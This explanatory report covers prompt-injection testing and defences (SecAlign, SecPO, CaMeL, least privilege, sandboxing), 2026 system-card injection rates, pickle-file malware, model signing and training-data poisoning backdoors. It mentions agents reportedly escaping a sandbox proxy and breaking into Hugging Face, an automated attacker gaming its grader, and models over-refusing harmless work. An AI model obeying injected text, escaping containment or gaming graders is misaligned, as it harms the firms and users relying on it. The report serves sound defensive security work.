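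These rates are for models from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. Developers publish robustness figures for newer models in their system cards.

### Errors in grading

When successes are rare, even a small grading error can distort the result. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5%, and the grader catches every real success but also counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the recorded successes will be false. If the grader instead has no false positives but misses 30% of real successes, the measured rate will be 0.35%. Either error could reverse the ranking of two strong models.

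An automated attacker adds to the problem because it learns to raise the score the grader gives it, whether or not its attacks work. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker raised its score with repetitive text that was almost no test of the defence, so they checked all the attacks by hand. They also warn that hostile text can fool the models used as graders, just as it can fool the models under test. Checks by ordinary code are safer, but AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes failed during their contest for human attackers, and human judges had to rule on appeals.

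Zou and colleagues also used automated grading, with human experts reviewing appeals. Appeals correct only wrongly denied credit, since a participant who wrongly received credit has no reason to appeal. Dziemian and colleagues used two graders in most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on points such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. Requiring both to agree should reduce false successes but also miss some real ones. The researchers based the pass mark on experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

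A tester can estimate both kinds of grading error by having a person regrade a random sample of recorded successes and another of recorded failures. The sample of failures has to be large. Even if the person confirms all 300 failures in a sample, up to 1% of the remaining failures could be successes that the grader missed, twice the rate reported for Opus 4.5.

### Narrow attack sets

Even with perfect grading, a test can miss flaws if its attacks are too weak or all of the same kind. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on models other than the ones they were written for. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. The sample of 44 is small, but Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern in their larger contest. A firm that develops its attacks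 on a cheap open model may therefore record no successes against a stronger one, and learn very little from the test.

The researchers also reran successful attacks on the same models. Many failed the second time, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A saved attack is therefore useful for regression testing only if the tester runs it several times.

Public attack sets become less useful over time because developers can train against them. Zou and colleagues planned to keep their leaderboard private and refresh it through new contests. A firm can do something similar on a small scale by withholding some of its attacks from the team that builds the defences.

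### Testing the model or the whole system

Both of Gray Swan's contests mainly tested models. In the later one, the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect some of these models. Attackers could also read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. These choices make the results look worse than they might be in a real product. However, the contest gave each attack only one turn and did not test repeated attacks on the same agent over several days, which could make the results look better.

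A test of the recruiting tool should therefore include its real filters, permissions and retrieval store, or faithful copies. If a recruiter has to approve every invitation, the firm needs to know how often a hidden instruction gets past both the model and the recruiter. A model's published success rate can help the firm choose between models, but it doesn't measure this combined rate.

Extra layers of defence appear to slow attackers down, but they don't stop all of them. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory task, and about 34% solved the final one, which had defences in several steps. Part of the drop may be because some players ran out of time or interest.

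To measure what one layer of defence contributes, testers need to have the same attackers make the same number of attempts on the system with and without that layer. In Nasr and colleagues' human contest, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter, and 23.8% succeeded with one. The difference probably arose because different people attacked the two versions, or tried harder on one of them, rather than because the filter made the model easier to fool.

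Public testing is also moving closer to real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bounty for prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it as an agent. Gray Swan ran the bounty, and several AI developers sponsored it.

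## How are models and agents hardened against hostile input?

Suppose the tests show that a hidden instruction in a CV makes the recruiting tool send an undeserved invitation once in every 50 attempts. The firm can look for a model that follows such instructions less often, which mostly depends on how the provider trains it. The firm can also change the tool so that the model cannot send the invitation even if it follows the instruction. These two defences fail in different ways, and specialists disagree about how far to rely on the model's own resistance.

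### Training a model to resist

Training a model to resist hostile input requires hostile examples and a signal that marks one response as better than another. In an instruction hierarchy, developers rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above the text that tools return. The training signal is a reward for obeying the higher-ranked source when two conflict. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes a related method, StruQ, which uses reserved markers to separate instructions and data into different fields and trains the model to favour the instruction field. The surrounding software must keep untrusted text inside the data field.

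Adversarial training gets its examples from an attacker, usually another model. The attacker searches for inputs that cause the current model to fail, the developers train the model to respond correctly to them, and the attacker then repeats the search on the improved version. The attacker needs to be strong because a model learns little from attacks it already resists. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from a Gray Swan contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI has since trained its newer models against GPT-Red.

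SecAlign and its successors use preference training, in which each example pairs a good and a bad response to the same input. To make the input, developers take an ordinary request, such as "summarise this CV", and paste an unrelated instruction into the text that comes with it. The undefended model writes both responses, the good one from the input without the injection and the bad one from the injected instruction alone, so no person has to label the examples. According to *RAISED* (2026), the later version SecAlign++ puts the injection before or after the clean text at random, so that the model cannot simply learn to ignore whatever comes last.

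The developers then adjust the weights by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each response $y$, this method compares the model in training with the undefended model:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the input with the injection, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to it, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability for the undefended model. If $g$ is the good response and $b$ the bad one, DPO minimises the loss

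$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(g) - r(b)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula ties the new model to the old one. The loss falls as the new model comes to favour the good response more than the old model did.

This formula covers only inputs in the training set. A low loss means that the model handles the sampled attacks well, and developers hope that this carries over to other attacks. Instruction hierarchies and adversarial training have the same limitation, however strong the attacks used in training. Training on examples cannot guarantee that a model will handle every text someone might write.

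*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a trained defence that did not carry over to delayed attacks. Meta-SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for larger models, cut the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero. But attacks still succeeded 11.8% of the time when the planted instruction lay dormant until the user sent a harmless later message. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the newest message came from the user, whom the model was right to trust. The training examples had only one turn, so they did not include delayed attacks.

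A model trained to resist attacks can also learn the wrong rule from its training examples. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* links trained defences to shortcuts that cause false refusals and worse results on harmless inputs. For instance, a model that has learned to treat commands at the end of a document as suspicious might refuse to process a CV that ends "please contact my referees".

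### A stronger training method

The adaptive-attack study described in the last section broke Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that Meta-SecAlign's developers, some of whom also worked on SecPO, made two correctable mistakes.

They trace one of them to the $\pi_0$ terms. On an input with an injection, the undefended model tends to favour the hijacked response, so it is a poor baseline. Suppose it favours the bad response by 100 to 1, and training has brought the odds to even. Under DPO, this counts as a hundredfold improvement and the training pressure starts to fall, although the model is still as likely to obey the attacker as the user. SecPO calculates $\pi_0$ on the clean input instead. If the undefended model favours the good response there by a million to one, even odds count as a large shortfall. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chen and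 colleagues use, the next step pushes the model in the same direction as DPO would, but about twice as hard. The effect is largest for examples in which the injection changed the undefended model's behaviour the most.

The other mistake was training on weak attacks. To find stronger ones, Chen and colleagues had one model propose eight injections and another score them in each of 30 rounds. This gave 240 attempts per training example against the current version of the model being trained. For a small Llama model, this took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. They then reused the saved attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than three times the size, in seven hours on eight processors.

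The table shows the results for Qwen. DTaP contains 1,998 difficult scenarios in 12 areas of work. Chen and colleagues used 1,838 of them because they could not reproduce the rest. AgentDyn contains tasks in which the agent has to change its plans based on what it reads.

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
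| AgentDojo, search with up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

Both changes contributed. On a simpler test of following instructions, the search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 93.7% of cases. Stronger training attacks alone cut this to 60.9%, and the new formula cut it to 13.3%.

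This is the best published evidence here that training can help a model withstand a determined automated attacker. It deserves more weight than the near-zero scores that designers used to report on fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues used a search method that they had kept out of training, and a co-author on the adaptive-attack study confirmed their reproduction of it. Still, they were testing their own defence, and the 8.8% is only seven successes in 80 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. They also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. In a separate experiment with reasoning switched on, they trained the model by a different method on the same stronger attacks, and the DTaP rate was 15.5%.

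The method also assumes that the software correctly labels every piece of text as trusted or untrusted. This labelling is easy for a CV but harder for text such as an agent's own notes about a CV.

Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks, but other work still finds a trade-off between security and usefulness. *RAISED* reports that once SecAlign++ had brought successful attacks on a Gemma model close to zero, further training mainly made the model less useful. Other researchers try to design the model's architecture to separate instructions from data. *Heads of Security* (2026) found that the best version of one such design, ASIDE, had trouble calling tools, which is a serious fault in an agent.

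The attacks that still succeeded against SecPO tended to present the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would notice nothing wrong.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but David C doubts that anyone can fix it in a language model, and therefore relies mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary code that apply whatever the model outputs.

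He endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A job applicant can't read the firm's hiring policies or send email from its account, so the model shouldn't be able to do either while a CV is in its input. The recruiting tool could use one model call to score the CV and pass only the score to the part that sends invitations.

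Least privilege limits each tool to what its task requires. A general "send email" function lets a misled model write anything to anyone. If a firm's hiring agent can only send a fixed interview invitation to the address on the application form, the worst it can do with that function is invite someone who should not have been interviewed. Credentials can also be narrow and short-lived. A token that opens one mailbox for ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than a permanent password, even if nobody notices the theft. However, a short lifetime doesn't prevent misuse while the token is valid, and a misled agent can misuse it within seconds.

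A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where an agent can run code without reaching the rest of the computer. The software developer Simon Willison recommends one for any coding agent that runs unattended, with restricted outbound network access, monitoring, and no access to home directories, login keys or cloud credentials. He was commenting in August 2026 on an attack in which a classifier let an agent start a malicious program and then blocked the command meant to stop it. A reader pointed out to him that the model never followed an instruction from the website involved. The environment was hostile, so even a model that perfectly resisted injected instructions could have had the same problem.

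Outbound limits matter because stolen data has to leave by some route. The usual limit is an allowlist of addresses the agent may contact. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's account of its own products, lists incidents in which data left through approved domains. Data can leave through any permitted site that accepts uploads from anyone, so the list has to account for what each site allows as well as who owns it. The software that enforces the limit can also be faulty. Siddik records that, in the evaluation that ended at Hugging Face, OpenAI had confined the agents to an internal proxy for software packages, and that they reportedly escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy.

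Human approval is the usual safeguard for irreversible actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that listed when to stop and ask the user. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, it cut that rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, but the rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

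Those tests relied on traps such as ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so they measure how often a model asks first when it should, but give little evidence of how it behaves under attack. The policy was also text that the model read, so an attacker who can mislead the model about whom to invite may also be able to mislead it about whether to ask first. Putting the check in the email tool's code is safer because the model can't skip it there. The approval screen should then show the recruiter the candidate's details from the database, because a misled model may also write a misleading explanation of why the candidate qualifies.

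### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design, according to David C. It describes CaMeL, a system that sets the agent's course of action before any untrusted text arrives. For example, a user might ask an assistant, "Priya emailed me about a file she needs. Please send it to her."

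A planning model sees this request and nothing else. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Priya")
name    = read(message, "Which file does she want?")
file    = find_file(name)
send_email(to="Priya", attachment=file)
```

An ordinary interpreter runs the program line by line. The second line calls another model, which reads the email but has no tools and can return only a value, here a file name. The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before it runs `send_email`, it checks the labels against policies people have written in code, such as one that allows an attachment to go only to someone with permission to read it.

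If the email contains hidden instructions to send the payroll file to a stranger, they never reach the planning model, so the program still has four steps and still sends one attachment to Priya. No trained model offers this guarantee, which holds however cleverly the attacker writes and even if the reading model is completely fooled.

The hidden text can still change the file name. If the reading model returns "payroll", the interpreter will find the payroll file and reach the last line. The policy stops the email unless Priya has permission to read that file. If she does, perhaps because someone set up the shared folder carelessly, the payroll goes out, and an attacker who has taken over her account would receive it. The design also can't ensure that the email's content is true. If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the attacker could have dictated the summary.

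The guarantee covers which steps run and where each piece of labelled data may flow. Its strength depends on the policies and permissions behind it, and it assumes that the interpreter has no bugs.

This design works less well for tasks whose steps nobody can know in advance. A program can contain conditions, so the assistant could handle a task like one in AgentDyn, where it must look up the rating of some shoes and buy another pair if the rating is below 4.0. But the planning model can't plan the steps for "deal with whatever Priya is asking for" without knowing what her email says. The assistant can refuse, ask the user after reading each message, or let the email influence the plan and lose the guarantee. Strict policies also interrupt legitimate work, because anything the program calculates from a value in an email is treated as untrusted too. Someone then has to approve the step or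 loosen the policy.

Simpler designs give up some flexibility. A June 2025 follow-up paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, cited by David C, describes different architectures for different situations. In the most restrictive, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, much as CaMeL does, but without the labels.

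The pattern that best suits the recruiting tool gives each document to a separate model call that can return only a limited kind of answer, such as a score from 1 to 10. Ordinary code then ranks the scores. A CV written to manipulate the model can still raise its own score, but it can't lower anyone else's or reach the email function. This would meet most of the firm's needs, and an engineer could build it in an afternoon.

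Meta's "Rule of Two" is a rule of thumb for deciding when an agent needs this kind of attention. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session unless a person supervises it: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The recruiting tool has all three. The rule is easy to apply and targets the theft of private data well, but it is weaker against other harms. If the tool had no access to private files, it would satisfy the rule, but a CV could still make it invite the wrong person.

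Larger vendors have begun to build systems with stronger guarantees. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft developed FIDES, which tracks how information flows through an agent to block indirect prompt injection deterministically.

### What the 2026 system cards report

When providers release a model, they describe its abilities, tests and safeguards in a system card. Cards from the second half of 2026 report much lower success rates for prompt injection than those from a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5, which then led the field, succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

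*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the corresponding results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published alongside results for competitors' models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra uses 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan contests earlier in 2026.

| Model | Who reported it | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
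| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | OpenAI | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table. Both tests allowed the same number of attempts and used attacks from the same company, but the two figures differ by seven points. The laboratories may have used different selections of attacks, settings or versions of the model. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. If OpenAI's test were harder by the same proportion for every model, Astra would score about 6% on Anthropic's version, which is still worse than Opus 5, but nobody has shown that the proportion is the same.

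Comparisons within one laboratory's test are safer. By OpenAI's figures, Astra's rate was about two-thirds lower than Sol's, although it is unclear from the card how much of the reduction came from the safeguards. Both laboratories also replayed a collection of existing attacks, and the adaptive-attack study showed how much a fixed set can overstate a model's robustness.

OpenAI's internal test with GPT-Red gives lower success rates because it counts single queries. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that percentages like these measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once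 in 100 tries.

The setting an agent works in can affect its resistance to attack more than the choice of model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. VentureBeat also reports that single adaptive attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. A firm whose agent clicks through web pages therefore learns very little from coding results, even for the same model.

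In the most striking result from the 2026 cards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of thumb from the last section, that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3% across similar scenarios.

### Can training fix prompt injection?

David C points out that a language model reads instructions and data as one run of tokens. He therefore advises organisations to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to manage the remaining risk through design. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, but said it was aiming for agents that can do high-value work without significant risk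 of injection.

The best reply comes from Chen and colleagues, who accept that no model is perfectly secure but deny that this makes models useless as a defence. They argue that SecPO shows "a model alone can be very robust", and note that sandboxes once believed to offer guarantees have failed too. The comparison is partly fair, because CaMeL's guarantee depends on a correct interpreter and correct policies, and real software often lacks both.

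There is some informal evidence that training helps models resist prompt injection. Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded in 6,000 attempts. He thinks the laboratories' training makes attacks much harder, but he still would not recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. Both positions are reasonable, because the challenge involved only volunteers attacking one agent with one secret and doesn't establish what a paid and patient attacker could do.

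The two sides disagree more about what a low failure rate permits than about the facts. Someone who sends one hostile CV to a tool with a 0.2% failure rate will almost certainly fail. An attacker who can send thousands, or who finds one wording that works and reuses it against every customer of the same model, is much more likely to succeed. Training mainly changes how often attacks work, while limits on privileges mainly change how much damage a successful attack can do. A firm can calculate that damage without predicting what attackers will think of next.

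Even with better training, it may still be hard to define how a model should treat untrusted text. Developers can train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, but users often want an assistant to act on requests in an email. Chen and colleagues describe a harder goal, following an instruction in untrusted text only if it is consistent with what the user wants, and they regard doing this reliably as an open problem. An instruction may be relevant to the task but not authorised by the user. An attacker may not need to give an instruction at all, since a false bug report could lead a coding agent to install a particular package without being told to. People fall for false reports too, so it is hard to specify what the model should have done.

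Lowering the injection rate further can also make a model too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed only 70.0% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDyn, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, largely because it refused harmless requests. Their own small model completed 71.7%. A firm choosing a model for its low injection rate should also test it on the firm's ordinary tasks, because staff frustrated by an agent's refusals may switch to one with fewer protections.

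For the recruiting tool, the evidence supports settling the design first. If each CV can affect only its own score and a recruiter approves the invitations, the firm can tolerate a model that is occasionally fooled. A more resistant model then leaves recruiters fewer false scores to catch. An open-ended assistant that reads email and acts on it can't be confined as tightly, so its owner has to rely more on the model's training.

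## How are model files, weights and training data protected?

The defences in the last section assume that nobody has tampered with the model itself. Suppose the firm with the recruiting tool stops paying for a hosted model and downloads an open one from Hugging Face, a public hub that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The firm then fine-tunes the model on its past hiring decisions and runs it on its own servers. Downloading, fine-tuning and running the model each give an attacker a different opportunity.

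| Step | What can go wrong | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Download | the file comes from an impostor, or someone has altered it | checking the publisher's signature |
| Inspection | the file contains hidden code | a safe file format, a scanner |
| Loading | the hidden code runs | a restricted loader inside a sandbox |
| Fine-tuning | some of the training examples are poisoned | records of origin, access control, screening |
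| Release | nobody knows which components the system contains | a bill of materials, a new signature |
| Service | someone copies the weights | few people with access, narrow interfaces, limits on outbound data |

### Files that run code

Although a model file mostly holds numbers, loading one can run an attacker's code. Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program, a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object that Python carries out in order when someone loads the file. Some instructions fetch Python functions by name, and others call them. A harmless file might use them to call a function that reads the weights into memory, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and those commands run before anyone has queried the model. The code can also alter the model as it loads. Dark Reading's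 *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models* explains that this leaves no malware on the disk.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot misuse it in this way.

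The safetensors format has two limits. It stores only the weights, so the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else, and if the firm runs code from an unknown publisher, it again risks running malicious code. The format also doesn't keep out a backdoor trained into the weights, because the backdoor is part of the numbers it stores.

Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 45% of them. About 21% of the models had no version in another format. To use one of those models, a firm has to either convert it, which means loading it at least once, or find a safer way to load it.

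### Scanners and restricted loaders

A scanner checks the file for functions on a denylist, such as those that run system commands. A restricted loader blocks every function that isn't on an allowlist. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a restricted loader called the weights-only unpickler, which allows a short, fixed list of PyTorch's own functions.

PickleBall is a restricted loader with a different list of allowed functions for each library. It builds each list by analysing the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model of that type needs. This analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the firm has to repeat it only when the library changes. When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces any function missing from the list with a dummy that raises an error if it is called. A model that refers to an unlisted function but never calls it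 can therefore still load.

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | scanner, reads the file | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | scanner, watches the file load | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only unpickler | one fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
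| PickleBall | an allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners' miss rates are probably underestimates, because scanners had already found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face. Attackers can also design files to avoid denylists. *ShadowPickle* (2026) reports detection rates of about 95% for an established set of malicious files, but only 50% to 58% for a set based on a tool for bypassing scanners.

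False alarms matter more than the table suggests. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a scanner with ModelScan's error rates will flag about 63 harmless files for every malicious one. Staff who keep clearing false alarms will soon stop reading the alerts.

The restricted loaders' false alarms are much less random. The weights-only unpickler loaded every harmless model from 12 of the 16 libraries tested and none from the other four. PickleBall's failures were mostly in two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models whose files use inconsistent function names. Excluding those two versions, it loaded 182 of 189 harmless models, or 96%. It therefore makes sense to try the weights-only unpickler first, since it is already part of PyTorch, and to consider PickleBall for libraries whose models the unpickler can't load.

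Neither loader is perfect. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to cause harm, although they knew of no such attack. Even with a restricted loader, the firm should open an unfamiliar file in a sandbox with few privileges and no outbound network access.

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a scanner designed to work without lists of functions. It counts how often each type of instruction appears in a file, and a classifier trained on labelled examples uses those counts to predict whether the file is malicious. On files the researchers had collected, the best version caught 87.5% of malicious models and flagged about 3% of harmless ones. It also caught all nine files they had built from published techniques for evading scanners. It takes less than a millisecond per file and needs no setup for each library.

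SafePickle did worse on files from outside its own collection. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it missed 7% of malicious models and flagged 39% of harmless ones. By their own figures, PickleBall missed no malicious models and blocked only 20% of harmless ones. Yet they report a higher F1, a score that combines both kinds of error, for SafePickle (81%) than for PickleBall (76%) on those files. That can't be right, because SafePickle made more errors of both kinds, and the usual formula gives it an F1 of about 59%. None of the tests included an attacker who knew how the classifier worked, and such attackers have broken many prompt-injection defences.

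The two studies' results for ModelScan also differ. Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged every harmless file, including those in PickleBall's collection. Kellas and colleagues had found that it flagged 6.3% of the harmless files in that collection. The difference may come from the settings, since Ohayon and colleagues counted any reported issue as a detection. A firm choosing a scanner should test it on a few hundred models of the kind the firm uses, with the settings it plans to keep.

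### Malware on Hugging Face

In February 2025, ReversingLabs, a software security company, reported that attackers had used pickle files to distribute malware through Hugging Face. Ohayon and colleagues later tested four of the files and traced them to two model repositories. The attackers placed malicious instructions early in each file and deliberately corrupted the data. The corruption could confuse a scanner that expected a well-formed file, but Python still ran the instructions as it read them.

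A restricted loader would have stopped this attack, because it checks each function as the file loads and would have blocked the malicious one before reaching the corrupted part. Accepting only safetensors files would also have worked. Scanners have since improved, but not enough to rely on. Ohayon and colleagues tested several on these four files and a fifth malicious file from Hugging Face. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of the five, and Fickling caught one.

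### Signatures and bills of materials

A signature lets the firm check that it has received exactly the files the publisher released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a specification and a free tool for signing models. The tool calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens). A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The tool lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs.

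The organisation that trained or fine-tuned a model usually signs it. The organisation can use a private key or certificate that it manages itself, or use Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing identity, such as a work email account, and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so the organisation can notice if someone else signs in its name.

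To verify the model, the firm recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. It also has to check that the signer is the one it expected, because an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious model. Checking the signature is better than comparing the files with hashes on the download page, since anyone who took over the page could change both the files and the hashes. Such a takeover is plausible, given that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Ohayon and colleagues also mention leaked access keys, which could let attackers upload files under a trusted vendor's name. A leaked upload key wouldn't let them sign as the vendor, as long as the vendor kept its signing key elsewhere.

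A valid signature shows where the files came from and that nobody has changed them since they were signed. It doesn't show that the model behaves well, because a backdoored model can be hashed and signed like any other. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher will sign the model without knowing it is poisoned.

An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a system, in a form that software can search. For the recruiting tool, it would include the base model with its version and hash, the fine-tuning dataset, the software libraries, and the supplier of each. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets.

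The list is useful when a component is found to be compromised. If researchers find a poisoned dataset, a firm with 40 AI systems can look up which ones used it instead of asking 40 teams. But the list doesn't prevent a compromise, and it can be no more accurate than what suppliers disclose. The entry for the base model's training data may well be blank, since many developers don't publish that information.

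### Protecting training data

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, when someone collected it and who has changed it. With a hash of each document, the firm can tell whether anyone has altered its copy. The record won't show that a web page was already poisoned when the firm collected it, but the firm can use it to find everything else from the same source.

Access control limits who can change the data. RAND's guide to the building stages recommends isolating the training environment and giving each person only the access their role requires. For the recruiting tool, these limits should cover the labels as well as the CVs, since someone who can change "rejected" to "hired" can teach the model to favour candidates of their choice. Access control gives less protection against what the CVs say, because the applicants wrote them.

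The remaining defence is to screen the data for signs of tampering before training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI laboratories, requires outside data to stay in an isolated area until both automated tools and people have checked it. But it describes the best available tools as insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and reliable detection as an open research problem.

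An attacker doesn't need to poison much data, which makes the problem harder. Earlier researchers usually assumed that attackers had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger models received more ordinary training data. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times.

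The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary data as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. At the 0.1% that earlier work had assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

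Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which is more relevant to the recruiting tool. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The firm therefore can't count on a large archive of honest CVs to dilute a few hundred poisoned ones.

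The backdoor in the pretraining result made models produce gibberish, which is less harmful and easier to measure than making an agent leak data or misuse a tool. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The largest of the 72 models was small by current standards. The finding is good evidence that scale alone doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't show that anyone can put a dangerous backdoor into a commercial model with 250 web pages.

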